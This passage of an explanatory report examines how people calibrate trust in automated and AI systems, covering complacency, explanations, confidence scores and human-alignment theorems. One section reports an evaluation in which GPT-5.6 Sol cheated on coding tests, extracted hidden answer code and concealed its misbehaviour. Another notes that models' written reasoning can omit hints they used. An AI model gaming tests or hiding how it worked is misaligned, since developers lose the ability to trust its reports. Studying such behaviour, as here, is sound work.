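| Greatly improved, in conditions where it fails as often as the original | 1,000 | 20% | 800 |

The number of errors that get through is the number the system makes multiplied by the share that operators miss. In this example, that share quadruples from 20 to 80 per cent, so the engineers have to cut the errors to less than a quarter, or below 250, for the improvement to help. The moderately improved system makes 400 errors, and 320 of them get through, compared with 200 before. A system that makes fewer than 200 errors in total lets fewer through than the original even if nobody checks anything.

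Complacency is most dangerous when a system is reliable enough that people stop watching it but not reliable enough to run unsupervised. This is a reason to be cautious about moderate improvements, but not a reason to avoid making systems reliable.

Some of the lost vigilance may be a sensible response to the system's greater reliability. Careful operators of the original system found an error about once every 12 or 13 cases. If they worked just as carefully with the greatly improved system, they would find one every 1,250 cases, and they probably have other work to do. A fall in the detection rate shows complacency only if they now check less than would be ideal.

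The calculation counts every error equally, which may be its biggest weakness. Engineers can most easily find and fix the errors that happen often, so the ones that remain may be unusual and severe. If each of the 8 remaining errors does more than 25 times as much harm as one of the original 200, the improved system does more harm than the old one. That seems unlikely for a truck that occasionally stops for no reason, but a single uncaught error can be fatal in a missile battery like the Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

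Operators may also need their old vigilance again. Suppose the convoy drives into dust, or a software update changes the truck's behaviour, and the greatly improved system starts making errors as often as the original. The operators still catch only 20 per cent of them, so 800 get through in 10,000 cases. With their former habits, they would have missed only 200.

With the same numbers, the improved system would have to spend about a quarter of its time in such conditions before it let through more errors overall than the original. That supports the engineers' case. But the errors would come close together, when the convoy was least able to cope with them, and people who haven't checked anything for months may not notice that conditions have changed. A buyer should ask how often the system fails, what happens when it does, and whether anyone would still notice the failure.

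### Can displays or explanations make up for errors?

If people lose too much trust in a machine after seeing it make errors, a natural remedy is to show them what it is doing. Konaev and colleagues describe a series of Pentagon studies on a simulated robotic mule that accompanied a squad of soldiers on foot. In one study, the mule displayed its goal (such as returning to base), its current priority (such as saving time), and how much extra fuel its plan would use.

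In another study from the series, participants' trust fell when the mule made errors, and displaying information of this kind did not offset the loss. Participants had more confidence in the abilities of a reliable mule, and also found it more likeable, more intelligent and safer to work with.

The displays may not have failed, since a mule that makes errors deserves less trust. They would have been useful if they had helped people predict which of the mule's actions to doubt, but average trust ratings can't show whether they did.

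In a separate experiment, people carried out reconnaissance missions with a robot that explained its decisions. When the robot was highly capable, its explanations did not significantly affect trust. Konaev and colleagues conclude that reliability may matter more than transparency and explainability, though they call for more research on how these properties interact. The experiment supports only a modest version of that conclusion, because people who already trust a robot that keeps getting things right have little room to trust it more and little need for reasons. Explanations are more useful when a robot is sometimes wrong and people must decide whether to follow it in a given case.

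Neither study suggests that a better screen can make up for poor performance. A team with a limited budget and an unreliable robot should usually fix the robot first.

### When nobody can say how reliable the system is

All these arguments depend on being able to measure the machine's reliability. Testers can count failures when a truck has to brake at obstacles, but it has become difficult even to agree on what counts as a failure for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

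In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

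GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored the cheating attempts.

- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
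- Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, though it believed from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

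Someone deciding whether to give the model a job has good reason to prefer the lowest estimate, because a developer who asks for a working program does not want one that merely passes the tests. But even that estimate would be a poor guide to how much to trust the model. It is the length of task at which the model fails half the time, and most people would want to know which tasks it can complete almost every time. METR also believes that the rate of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the task, so a developer who gives different instructions may get a different rate.

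The developer's own experience may not settle the matter either. METR observed that the model sometimes hid its misbehaviour. A soldier can see a truck hit a rock, but a developer whose program passes every test may not know that the model found a way to see the tests in advance. The developer will probably count the program as a success and trust the model more next time.

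## Do explanations help people know when to rely on a system?

A developer who can't tell how a model passed its tests could ask the model to explain what it did. DARPA hoped to get similar explanations from machine learning systems in general, and in 2016 it launched a programme on explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) reports that the programme aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

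An explanation can raise people's trust, improve their decisions, or help them tell right advice from wrong. These effects are easy to confuse because they can occur together, but each can also occur alone.

Suppose a bank's loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from an AI system that is right about 80 of them. The officer follows the advice in 60 of the 80 cases where it is right and 10 of the 20 where it is wrong, and so makes 70 good decisions. After the bank adds explanations, the officer follows the advice in 68 of the 80 right cases and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, and so makes 76 good decisions.

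The officer now makes better decisions, but is no better at telling good advice from bad. The officer is 10 percentage points more likely to follow the system's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Decisions improved only because the system is usually right. If it were right about only 40 of the 100 applications, the same change would reduce the number of good decisions from 60 to 58.

### Four explanations of one refusal

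One of the applicants wants to borrow $10,000. She earns $40,000 a year, owes $18,000, missed a payment last year and has had the same job for eight years. The system recommends refusing the loan, and it could explain this in several ways.

- Feature attribution shows how much each fact contributed to the recommendation. A bar chart might show that her debts pushed strongly towards refusal and the missed payment pushed weakly the same way, while her steady job pushed towards approval. For a text, the system might highlight the words that mattered most, and for an image it might colour the important regions.
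- An example-based explanation shows similar cases, such as three past borrowers with records like hers who failed to repay.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the recommendation. With debts below $12,000, the system would have recommended approval.
- A language model can write its reasons in prose. It might say that her debts are high for her income and that the missed payment suggests she is already struggling.

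Any of these explanations could expose a factual mistake. If the applicant has a letter showing that she paid off most of her debts last month, the officer can see that the system used an old figure. But if the facts are correct, none of them shows whether she would repay the loan, which is what the officer needs to know.

### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.19 to 0.20 between explainability and trust. Explainability accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. They describe the correlation as "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" elsewhere. "Weak" is correct on the scale they use, where moderate correlations start at 0.3. The correlation is also weaker than the one between performance and trust in Hancock and colleagues' robot studies, though those covered different systems.

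The studies' results varied widely around the average, and about 78 per cent of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. If Atf and Lewis estimated the size of these differences correctly, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.4 in most settings. The direction of causation is also unclear, because someone who already trusts a system may judge its explanations more generously.

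As in the robot studies, even a strong correlation would not show whether people's trust is calibrated. Atf and Lewis cite a warning from Rudin and colleagues, who advocate models simple enough for people to understand directly, that such models may produce distrust and that their value is in letting users work out whether to trust them. A study in which explanations led people to rightly distrust a bad system would lower the correlation and make explanations look less useful.

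### Explanations and decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the best summary of the evidence on how explanations affect decisions. It combines experiments from 27 articles in which separate groups of people received different kinds of support for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review was genuine.

People who received AI advice with explanations outperformed people who worked without support by 0.52 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice did better than about 70 per cent of those without support. Nearly all of this benefit seems to have come from the advice rather than the explanations, because people who received both outperformed people who received only the advice by just 0.09 standard deviations. On the same assumption, the average person who received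 both did better than about 54 per cent of those who received only the advice.

Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, using signs such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The gain from adding explanations was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

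The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The estimated gains were 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the gain from feature attribution differed significantly from zero, but the three did not differ significantly from one another, so on this evidence a bank has no good reason to prefer feature attribution. Haag suggests that it matters more whether an explanation suits the task. A counterfactual, for instance, may be of little use to an officer sorting applications quickly but very useful to an applicant who wants to know how to qualify next year.

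These figures measure accuracy, and Haag's analysis did not cover trust calibration. An average gain near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations led them to accept both more good advice and more bad advice, and the two effects cancelled out.

### A test of calibration

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) measured calibration more directly in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 people in the UK 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma. A second score indicated how reliable the prediction was, and a coloured map showed which parts of the image had influenced it. For each case, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The 10 per cent who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

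Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none. The groups differed in how they were introduced to the system. One group received the least information and no examples. Three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The last group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the system's prediction even though the lesion was the same.

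Learning about this weakness raised trust to an average of about 73 out of 100, compared with about 67 in the group given the least information. Ventura and colleagues calculated calibration as the distance between people's trust ratings and six measures of the system's performance. Disclosing the weakness significantly changed the calibration of case-by-case trust on only three of these measures. It had no dependable effect on a general trust questionnaire that participants completed afterwards.

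Each person's 15 cases came from one of five sets, and the AI performed better on some sets than on others. The set accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in case-by-case trust but about 31 per cent of the variation in how well calibrated that trust was. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing. But the same pattern could also appear if everyone gave ratings of about 70 whatever they saw. People whose AI was right about 70 per cent of the time would then look well calibrated, and the others badly calibrated.

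Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence against learning, because they could not get their statistical model of calibration over time to work reliably. Participants also barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, judging it trustworthy and judging it accurate, although researchers treat trust and trustworthiness as separate concepts. Ratings of the three had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93.

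### How an explanation can sell a wrong answer

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared how explanations affect people when the AI is right and when it is wrong. They noted that explanations in earlier experiments had often brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI was usually much more accurate than they were. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people got 51 per cent right alone, the AI got 87 per cent, and people helped by the AI got 75 per cent. An explanation could look helpful there merely by persuading people to defer more, and they would have been more accurate still if they had always deferred to the AI.

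Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They asked 1,626 online workers either to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer the law school admission questions whose results Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The AI was correct on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law school questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which consisted of highlighted passages for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

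In all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly increase this benefit. For beer reviews, people were 89 per cent accurate when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88 per cent accurate when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

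For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could correctly classify the reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes made participants wary. The explanations may have done less harm because people already knew enough to notice their flaws.

The law school questions show most clearly how explanations can mislead. The researchers condensed an explanation for each correct answer from a test preparation book, then wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone and at about the same length. So participants who saw the AI recommend a wrong answer also saw a competent case for it. These explanations are limited as evidence in the same way as a lawyer's closing speech, which is meant to persuade whichever side is right.

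People may also be persuaded without following the argument. They may assume that a system which gives reasons must be competent, or judge an explanation by its fluency. If they see the AI's answer before forming their own, they may look for reasons to agree with it. Some interfaces try to counter this by making people decide first, but that is a change to how people work with AI. Better explanations may not solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues also had a person choose the highlighted passages in some reviews, and this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

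To make explanations less one-sided, one of their designs highlighted the best evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure about a review. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the AI improves accuracy only if people can then find the right answer themselves.

### When checking costs less than doing the work

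In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and that most experiments have used explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task alone. They therefore disagree that people are simply too gullible or lazy to benefit from explanations, as these results could suggest.

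If someone earns $1 for each correct answer and the AI is wrong one time in five, accepting its answers unchecked costs them an average of 20 cents per answer. Checking an answer is therefore worthwhile only if they value the effort at less than 20 cents.

| Task | Effort of doing it alone | Effort of checking the explanation | What a person who weighs costs does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, with a highlighted path | 50 cents | 10 cents | Checks the path |
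| Easy maze, with a highlighted path | 10 cents | 10 cents | Checks or solves it alone, so the explanation changes little |
| Law school question, with an argument | 50 cents | 50 cents | Accepts the AI's answer |

In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 participants work with a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes. As predicted, explanations reduced over-reliance in harder mazes but not in easy ones. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more, as did larger payments for correct answers. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the task was hard or the explanation was easy to understand.

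By the same logic, people have little reason to read a very reliable system's explanations, just as they have little reason to keep looking for its errors. If the AI in the example were wrong only once in 50 answers, checking would save 2 cents on average, so even a 10-cent check would not be worth it.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this well. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can check one by following it from the entrance to the exit. If the path runs into a wall, however, the person learns only that the explanation is wrong, because there may still be another way out.

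Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier research by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. The explanation did in five cases, including mazes and trivia questions, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They also did better together in three of the other 24 cases, but in those three the same was true when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

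The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting after the results were known. Whether an explanation lets people verify an answer is partly a matter of judgement, and they describe it as a matter of degree. There are also only five successes. Tasks in which people can verify answers may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much the participants already know.

If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation will rarely help the loan officer judge whether someone will repay. The officer can verify the applicant's debts and income, but nobody can verify a prediction about the next five years from a bar chart. Fok and Weld put financial lending among the tasks in which explanations neither let people verify the system's answer nor improved how well people and the system performed together. An explanation can still help the officer catch the outdated debt figure, because the officer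 can check that figure today.

### Explanations from language models

Chatbots usually explain their answers whether or not the user asks. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of these explanations. They gave 308 people difficult two-choice factual questions, each shown with an answer attributed to a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, and half were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

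The second-to-last column of the table shows how often participants got the question right in the experiment. The last column shows how often they would get it right with a model that was right 80 per cent of the time, assuming they responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants right, model 50% accurate | Participants right, model 80% accurate |
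|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found with an older kind of AI. They also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When people were given a full paragraph of reasons, the share who would have asked one fell from 71 to 28 per cent when Theta was right, and from 65 to 28 per cent when it was wrong.

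Sources, by contrast, made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of this benefit by raising agreement with wrong answers from 68 to 77 per cent, but it also raised agreement with right answers. With a model that was right 80 per cent of the time, people would therefore get the most answers right if they had both, though they would spot fewer of its mistakes than with sources alone. A designer has to decide whether overall accuracy matters more than catching errors, and the answer may be different for a quiz than for a medical question.

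Nobody in the table does very well. With a model that is right 50 per cent of the time, participants with sources did barely better than they would have by always following it, and with one that is right 80 per cent of the time, they would do much worse. This is partly because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Participants found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones even without explanations, so the exact figures may not carry over to everyday questions.

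Fok and Weld's account predicts that sources should help, because people can use them to verify an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts that many people won't bother, and indeed 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. People spent about two minutes on tasks where they opened one, compared with one minute on tasks where they didn't. When Theta was wrong, 37 per cent answered correctly if they had opened a source, compared with 24 per cent if they hadn't. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may explain only part of the difference.

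These sources were also unusually good. The researchers found that all were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues cite other research in which AI search tools gave inaccurate sources or made claims their sources did not support. A list of links can make an answer look credible to someone who never opens them, and some participants said the mere presence of sources had this effect on them.

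Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answers they were meant to support, in ways that were easy to check. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with these answers 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

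### Are the written reasons the real ones?

Kim and colleagues define an explanation as a case for why an answer is correct, which need not describe how the model arrived at it. For example, to make Theta's answers, they asked ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct and then why the incorrect answer was correct, and it wrote a case for each. When no sources were shown, participants rated how well the explanations justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

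An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what led the system to its answer. Many language models now write out their reasoning step by step before answering. A 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, cited by Atf and Lewis, found that such reasoning can misrepresent why a model gave its answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model got there. In 2025, researchers who planted hints in questions found that newer reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. Written reasoning can still be useful evidence about what a model is doing, especially on problems it can't solve without writing out the steps, but a factor that the reasoning leaves out may still have influenced the answer.

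Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether an explanation helps someone judge a single answer. If a highlighted path leads out of the maze, it doesn't matter whether the AI found it by searching or by guessing. Faithfulness matters when people want to know how a system will behave in other cases, or whether it reaches its answers in an acceptable way. If the loan system refused the applicant because of her postcode but gave her debts as the reason, the officer could confirm every figure in the explanation without learning that the bank was turning people down for where they live.

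The developer whose model may have cheated on its tests has the same difficulty. The model's account of its work would be very useful if it mentioned the cheating. If it describes only honest work, the developer still needs to run the program on tests the model has never seen.

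## Does it help if a system says how sure it is?

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right, whereas an explanation gives people material for judging that themselves. People who saw the AI's confidence on Bansal and colleagues' law school questions still misjudged which answers to accept, even though the score changes from case to case and should help them see which answers to doubt.

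### Calibrated confidence

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Among the answers to which it gives a confidence of 80 per cent, 80 per cent are right. A common measure of how far a system falls short of this is its expected calibration error (ECE). Testers put answers with similar confidence into groups, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

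ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × (gap between the group's average confidence and its share of right answers)

Suppose an AI judges whether a truck can safely drive over the objects in 100 photographs. It gives a confidence of 90 per cent for 40 of them and gets 32 right, which is 80 per cent. For the other 60 it gives 70 per cent and gets 45 right, which is 75 per cent. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. On average, the AI's confidence differs from its accuracy by 7 percentage points.

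A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. This AI is right 77 times in 100, so it could attach a confidence of 77 per cent to every photograph and have an ECE of zero, but a soldier couldn't tell which 23 answers to doubt. Averages can also hide large errors in confidence. An AI might give 80 per cent for 50 photographs taken in clear air and 50 taken in dust, and get 48 of the clear ones and 32 of the dusty ones right. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but badly overconfident in dust, where it is right only 64 per cent of the time.

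### The model's calibration and the person's

Calibrated confidence is a property of the model, whereas calibrated trust depends on how a person interprets the model's stated confidence. A soldier who treats 60 per cent as near certainty has poorly calibrated trust, even if the AI is right exactly 60 per cent of the time when it reports that figure. Another soldier can have calibrated trust in an overconfident AI by learning that it is right only about 75 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent.

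Improving a model's calibration could make decisions worse. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people sometimes made better decisions when the AI's confidence was uncalibrated than when it was calibrated. This could happen, for example, if people give the AI's confidence figures too little weight, because exaggerated figures would then compensate.

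A language model's confidence figure may never reach the person using it, because these models communicate mostly in prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) distinguishes two gaps between a model's internal confidence and a reader's confidence in its answers. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates likely right answers from likely wrong ones.

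Suppose a model's internal confidence is 90 per cent for one answer and 50 per cent for another, and both figures are accurate, but it writes both answers in the same assured tone. A reader who thinks each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right trusts the model too much. One who gives each answer a 70 per cent chance is right on average but still can't tell which answer to check. Wording that reflected the model's internal confidence would help this reader, provided that confidence was accurate.

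### Showing people the uncertainty

One of the Pentagon studies of the simulated robotic mule tested a display of uncertainty. According to Konaev and colleagues, participants understood the mule best when it showed its intent, its logic and the possible outcome. Showing its uncertainty as well did not raise their trust further.

Konaev and colleagues also cite contrary findings, including work by McGuirl and Sarter on decision aids and by Beller and colleagues on automated driving. In these studies, people considered machines more trustworthy when they conveyed uncertainty, which could also improve the human-machine team's performance. Konaev and colleagues suggest that information about uncertainty may help or confuse, depending on the mission and the person, and they call for more research.

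The findings may not conflict, since people can get better at telling which plans to doubt while their average trust stays the same. The team's performance is better evidence than average trust because it depends on whether people trusted the right plans.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) treated the accuracy of people's decisions and the calibration of their trust as separate outcomes. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) lists that work among several studies suggesting that AI support does not reliably improve decisions, and adds that people often struggle to judge from a confidence figure alone when to trust a prediction.

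Vodrahalli and colleagues collected data on how people respond when an AI states its confidence. Participants dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, identified American cities and guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their own confidence, saw the AI's, and could then revise theirs. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed the answers of 471 Americans who had been told that the AI was 80 per cent accurate. The higher the AI's confidence in an outcome, the further people shifted towards it, whatever they had thought at first. Their judgements improved on all four tasks, but they outperformed the AI only on the cities. On the paintings, their score rose from 72.7 to 82.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while the AI alone scored 86.7.

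### When it is a mistake to trust higher confidence more

It seems obvious that people should trust a prediction more when the system's confidence in it is higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that this can prevent them from making the best decisions, even if the system is perfectly calibrated. Their proof makes four assumptions:

- The outcome and the decision are both yes or no, and a decision that matches the outcome is better than one that doesn't.
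- The person forms their own confidence before seeing the system's, and the outcome is at least as common when that confidence is higher.
- The system's confidence is perfectly calibrated.
- The person is rational in a limited sense. If they would say yes at some pair of confidence levels (their own and the system's), they would also say yes if either level were higher and nothing else had changed.

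Adding numbers to a small case from the proof shows the problem. A soldier and an AI each judge 600 photographs of objects on a road. The soldier's confidence that an object is safe to drive over is low, medium or high, and the AI's is 40, 50 or 80 per cent. The table shows how many objects were in fact safe.

| Soldier's own confidence | AI gives 40% | AI gives 50% | AI gives 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
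| Low | 20 of 100 | no cases | no cases |
| Medium | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | no cases |
| High | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. It gives 300 photographs a 40 per cent chance of being safe, and 120 of them are. Its other two figures are equally accurate. The soldier's confidence is also informative. When it is low, 20 per cent of the objects are safe, compared with 50 per cent when it is medium and 60 per cent when it is high.

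The problem is in the middle column, where the AI gives 50 per cent. When the soldier has medium confidence that an object is safe, most objects are safe and the soldier should drive on, but when the soldier has high confidence, most are dangerous and the soldier should stop. Perhaps the AI's 50 per cent covers both ordinary debris, which makes people hesitate, and well-disguised mines, which look harmless. A soldier who drives on with medium confidence is unlikely to stop when they feel surer.

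The best possible policy gets 480 of the 600 decisions right. A soldier who trusts higher confidence more can get at most 420 right, by driving on in both of the middle cases. That is still better than the 360 that the soldier or the AI would get right alone. Calibrated confidence is therefore still useful, but the theorem shows that people who trust higher confidence more may not be able to get all of its value.

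The assumption describes people who don't know how their own confidence and the AI's combine, which is the usual situation. The shifts in confidence on Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks suggest that it describes them fairly well. One might still object to calling this soldier rational, because a soldier who had seen the table would rationally make an exception for the mines.

A better model may not solve the problem either. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even when the AI's confidence equals the true probability given all the information available to the AI. The soldier may have information that the AI lacks, and calibration doesn't account for it.

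### Fitting the system's confidence to its user

The missing property is what Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human-alignment. The AI's confidence is aligned with a person's if the outcome never becomes less likely when both confidence levels stay the same or rise. The confidence levels in the table don't meet this condition, because the share of safe objects in the middle column falls from 80 to 20 per cent as the soldier's confidence rises.

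When alignment is perfect, at least one of the best possible policies trusts the system more when its confidence is higher. When alignment is imperfect, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy of this kind falls short of the best possible policy by at most 2.5 times the alignment error. An error of 0.02 therefore lowers the chance of a right decision by at most 5 percentage points.

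Engineers can produce alignment through multicalibration, a technique first developed to make predictions fair to different groups. Here the groups are levels of the user's confidence, and the engineers calibrate the AI separately within each. In the example, the AI would replace its 50 per cent with 80 per cent when the soldier has medium confidence, and with 20 per cent when the soldier has high confidence. If the AI corrected its other figures in the same way, the soldier could follow it every time and get all 480 right.

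To do this, the AI must receive the soldier's confidence before it gives its own, and the engineers need records of past confidence and outcomes. They need more records if the soldier has more levels of confidence or rarely uses one of them. For one method, halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the number of records needed in theory.

This complicates the third step of the engineering argument, in which testers certify the finished system. They can certify a truck's calibration before any soldier has seen it, but they can certify its alignment only for the particular people they test it with. A new driver who is confident about different things could undo that alignment. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also warn that people may report their confidence inaccurately, which would distort both the test and the correction.

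The four tasks offer mixed evidence that alignment matters in practice. Alignment was best on the cities task, the only one on which people with the AI outperformed the AI alone. Calibration did not predict alignment well. The ECE was similar for paintings (0.084) and incomes (0.109), but the average alignment error was 20 times as large for incomes. However, people nearly matched the AI on incomes and fell well behind it on paintings, so other factors must also affect performance. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advised caution because they had compared different tasks, and called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

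Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later ran their own experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. Each point was worth 12 pence.

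Three groups of about 100 people used the same perfectly calibrated AI, and the researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, for example, players tended to see too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's confidence implied. When players' first guess was the worse bet, those in the two better-aligned groups then made the better bet more often than those in the least aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points.

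The cards may explain part of that difference. In the least aligned group, they pushed players towards the same errors the AI made, so the AI couldn't correct those errors. The theorem explains little of the difference, because the best score available to players who trusted higher confidence more was almost the same in every group.

For a fourth group, the researchers kept the least aligned group's way of choosing cards but realigned the AI using data from another 302 players. This is the closest test of what engineers could do, and the gain was only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when players' first guess had been the better bet and weak when it had been the worse one. The realignment reduced the largest alignment error only from 0.20 to 0.12, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from a better realignment.

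Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to rely on an AI. In the card game, the researchers grouped players' confidence into four levels, while the AI's confidence had 13. Without alignment, a player might have to learn the right decision for each of the 52 combinations, but with perfect alignment they need to learn only how high the AI's confidence must be to guess red at each of their own four levels.

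Corvelo Benz and colleagues express this in terms of regret, the total amount by which a learner's decisions fall short of the best ones. In the worst case, regret over T decisions grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of confidence levels that the person and the AI use. Under perfect alignment, a learner can keep regret to about √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on B.

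In replays of data from the card game and the four tasks, learning methods that exploited this structure did better than one that didn't, except on incomes. The learners were algorithms, so the results show how hard the problem is, not how fast people would solve it. The mathematics also assumes that learners see the outcome whatever they decide, but a loan officer never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

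### No rule is safe for every team

Instead of relying on intuition, a team could agree on a rule in advance, such as following whoever is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) asked what such a rule can guarantee if every team member is perfectly calibrated. The rule must turn the members' probabilities into a yes or a no without any knowledge of how their predictions are related, and only its accuracy counts.

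They set a low standard, calling a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate member of the team. They proved that a reliable rule must in effect always follow the same member. It can do otherwise only when another member is completely certain, giving a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

Their proof contains a recipe for building cases in which any other rule fails. Applied to a soldier and an AI who follow whoever is more confident, it can give these 32 photographs:

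| Photographs | Safe to drive over? | Soldier's probability that it is safe | AI's probability that it is safe | Result of following the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 75% | 20% | Wrong |
| 1 | No | 75% | 0% | Right |
| 12 | No | 0% | 20% | Right |
| 3 | Yes | 20% | 75% | Wrong |
| 1 | No | 0% | 75% | Right |
| 12 | No | 20% | 0% | Right |

Both are perfectly calibrated. The soldier gives a 75 per cent probability of being safe to the objects in four photographs, and three of them are safe. The soldier gives 20 per cent to those in 15 photographs, and three of those are safe. The AI's figures follow the same pattern. Each makes four mistakes alone, but the rule makes six, because a 20 per cent probability that an object is safe means 80 per cent confidence that it isn't, which is higher than the other's 75 per cent. Averaging the two probabilities produces the same six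 mistakes.

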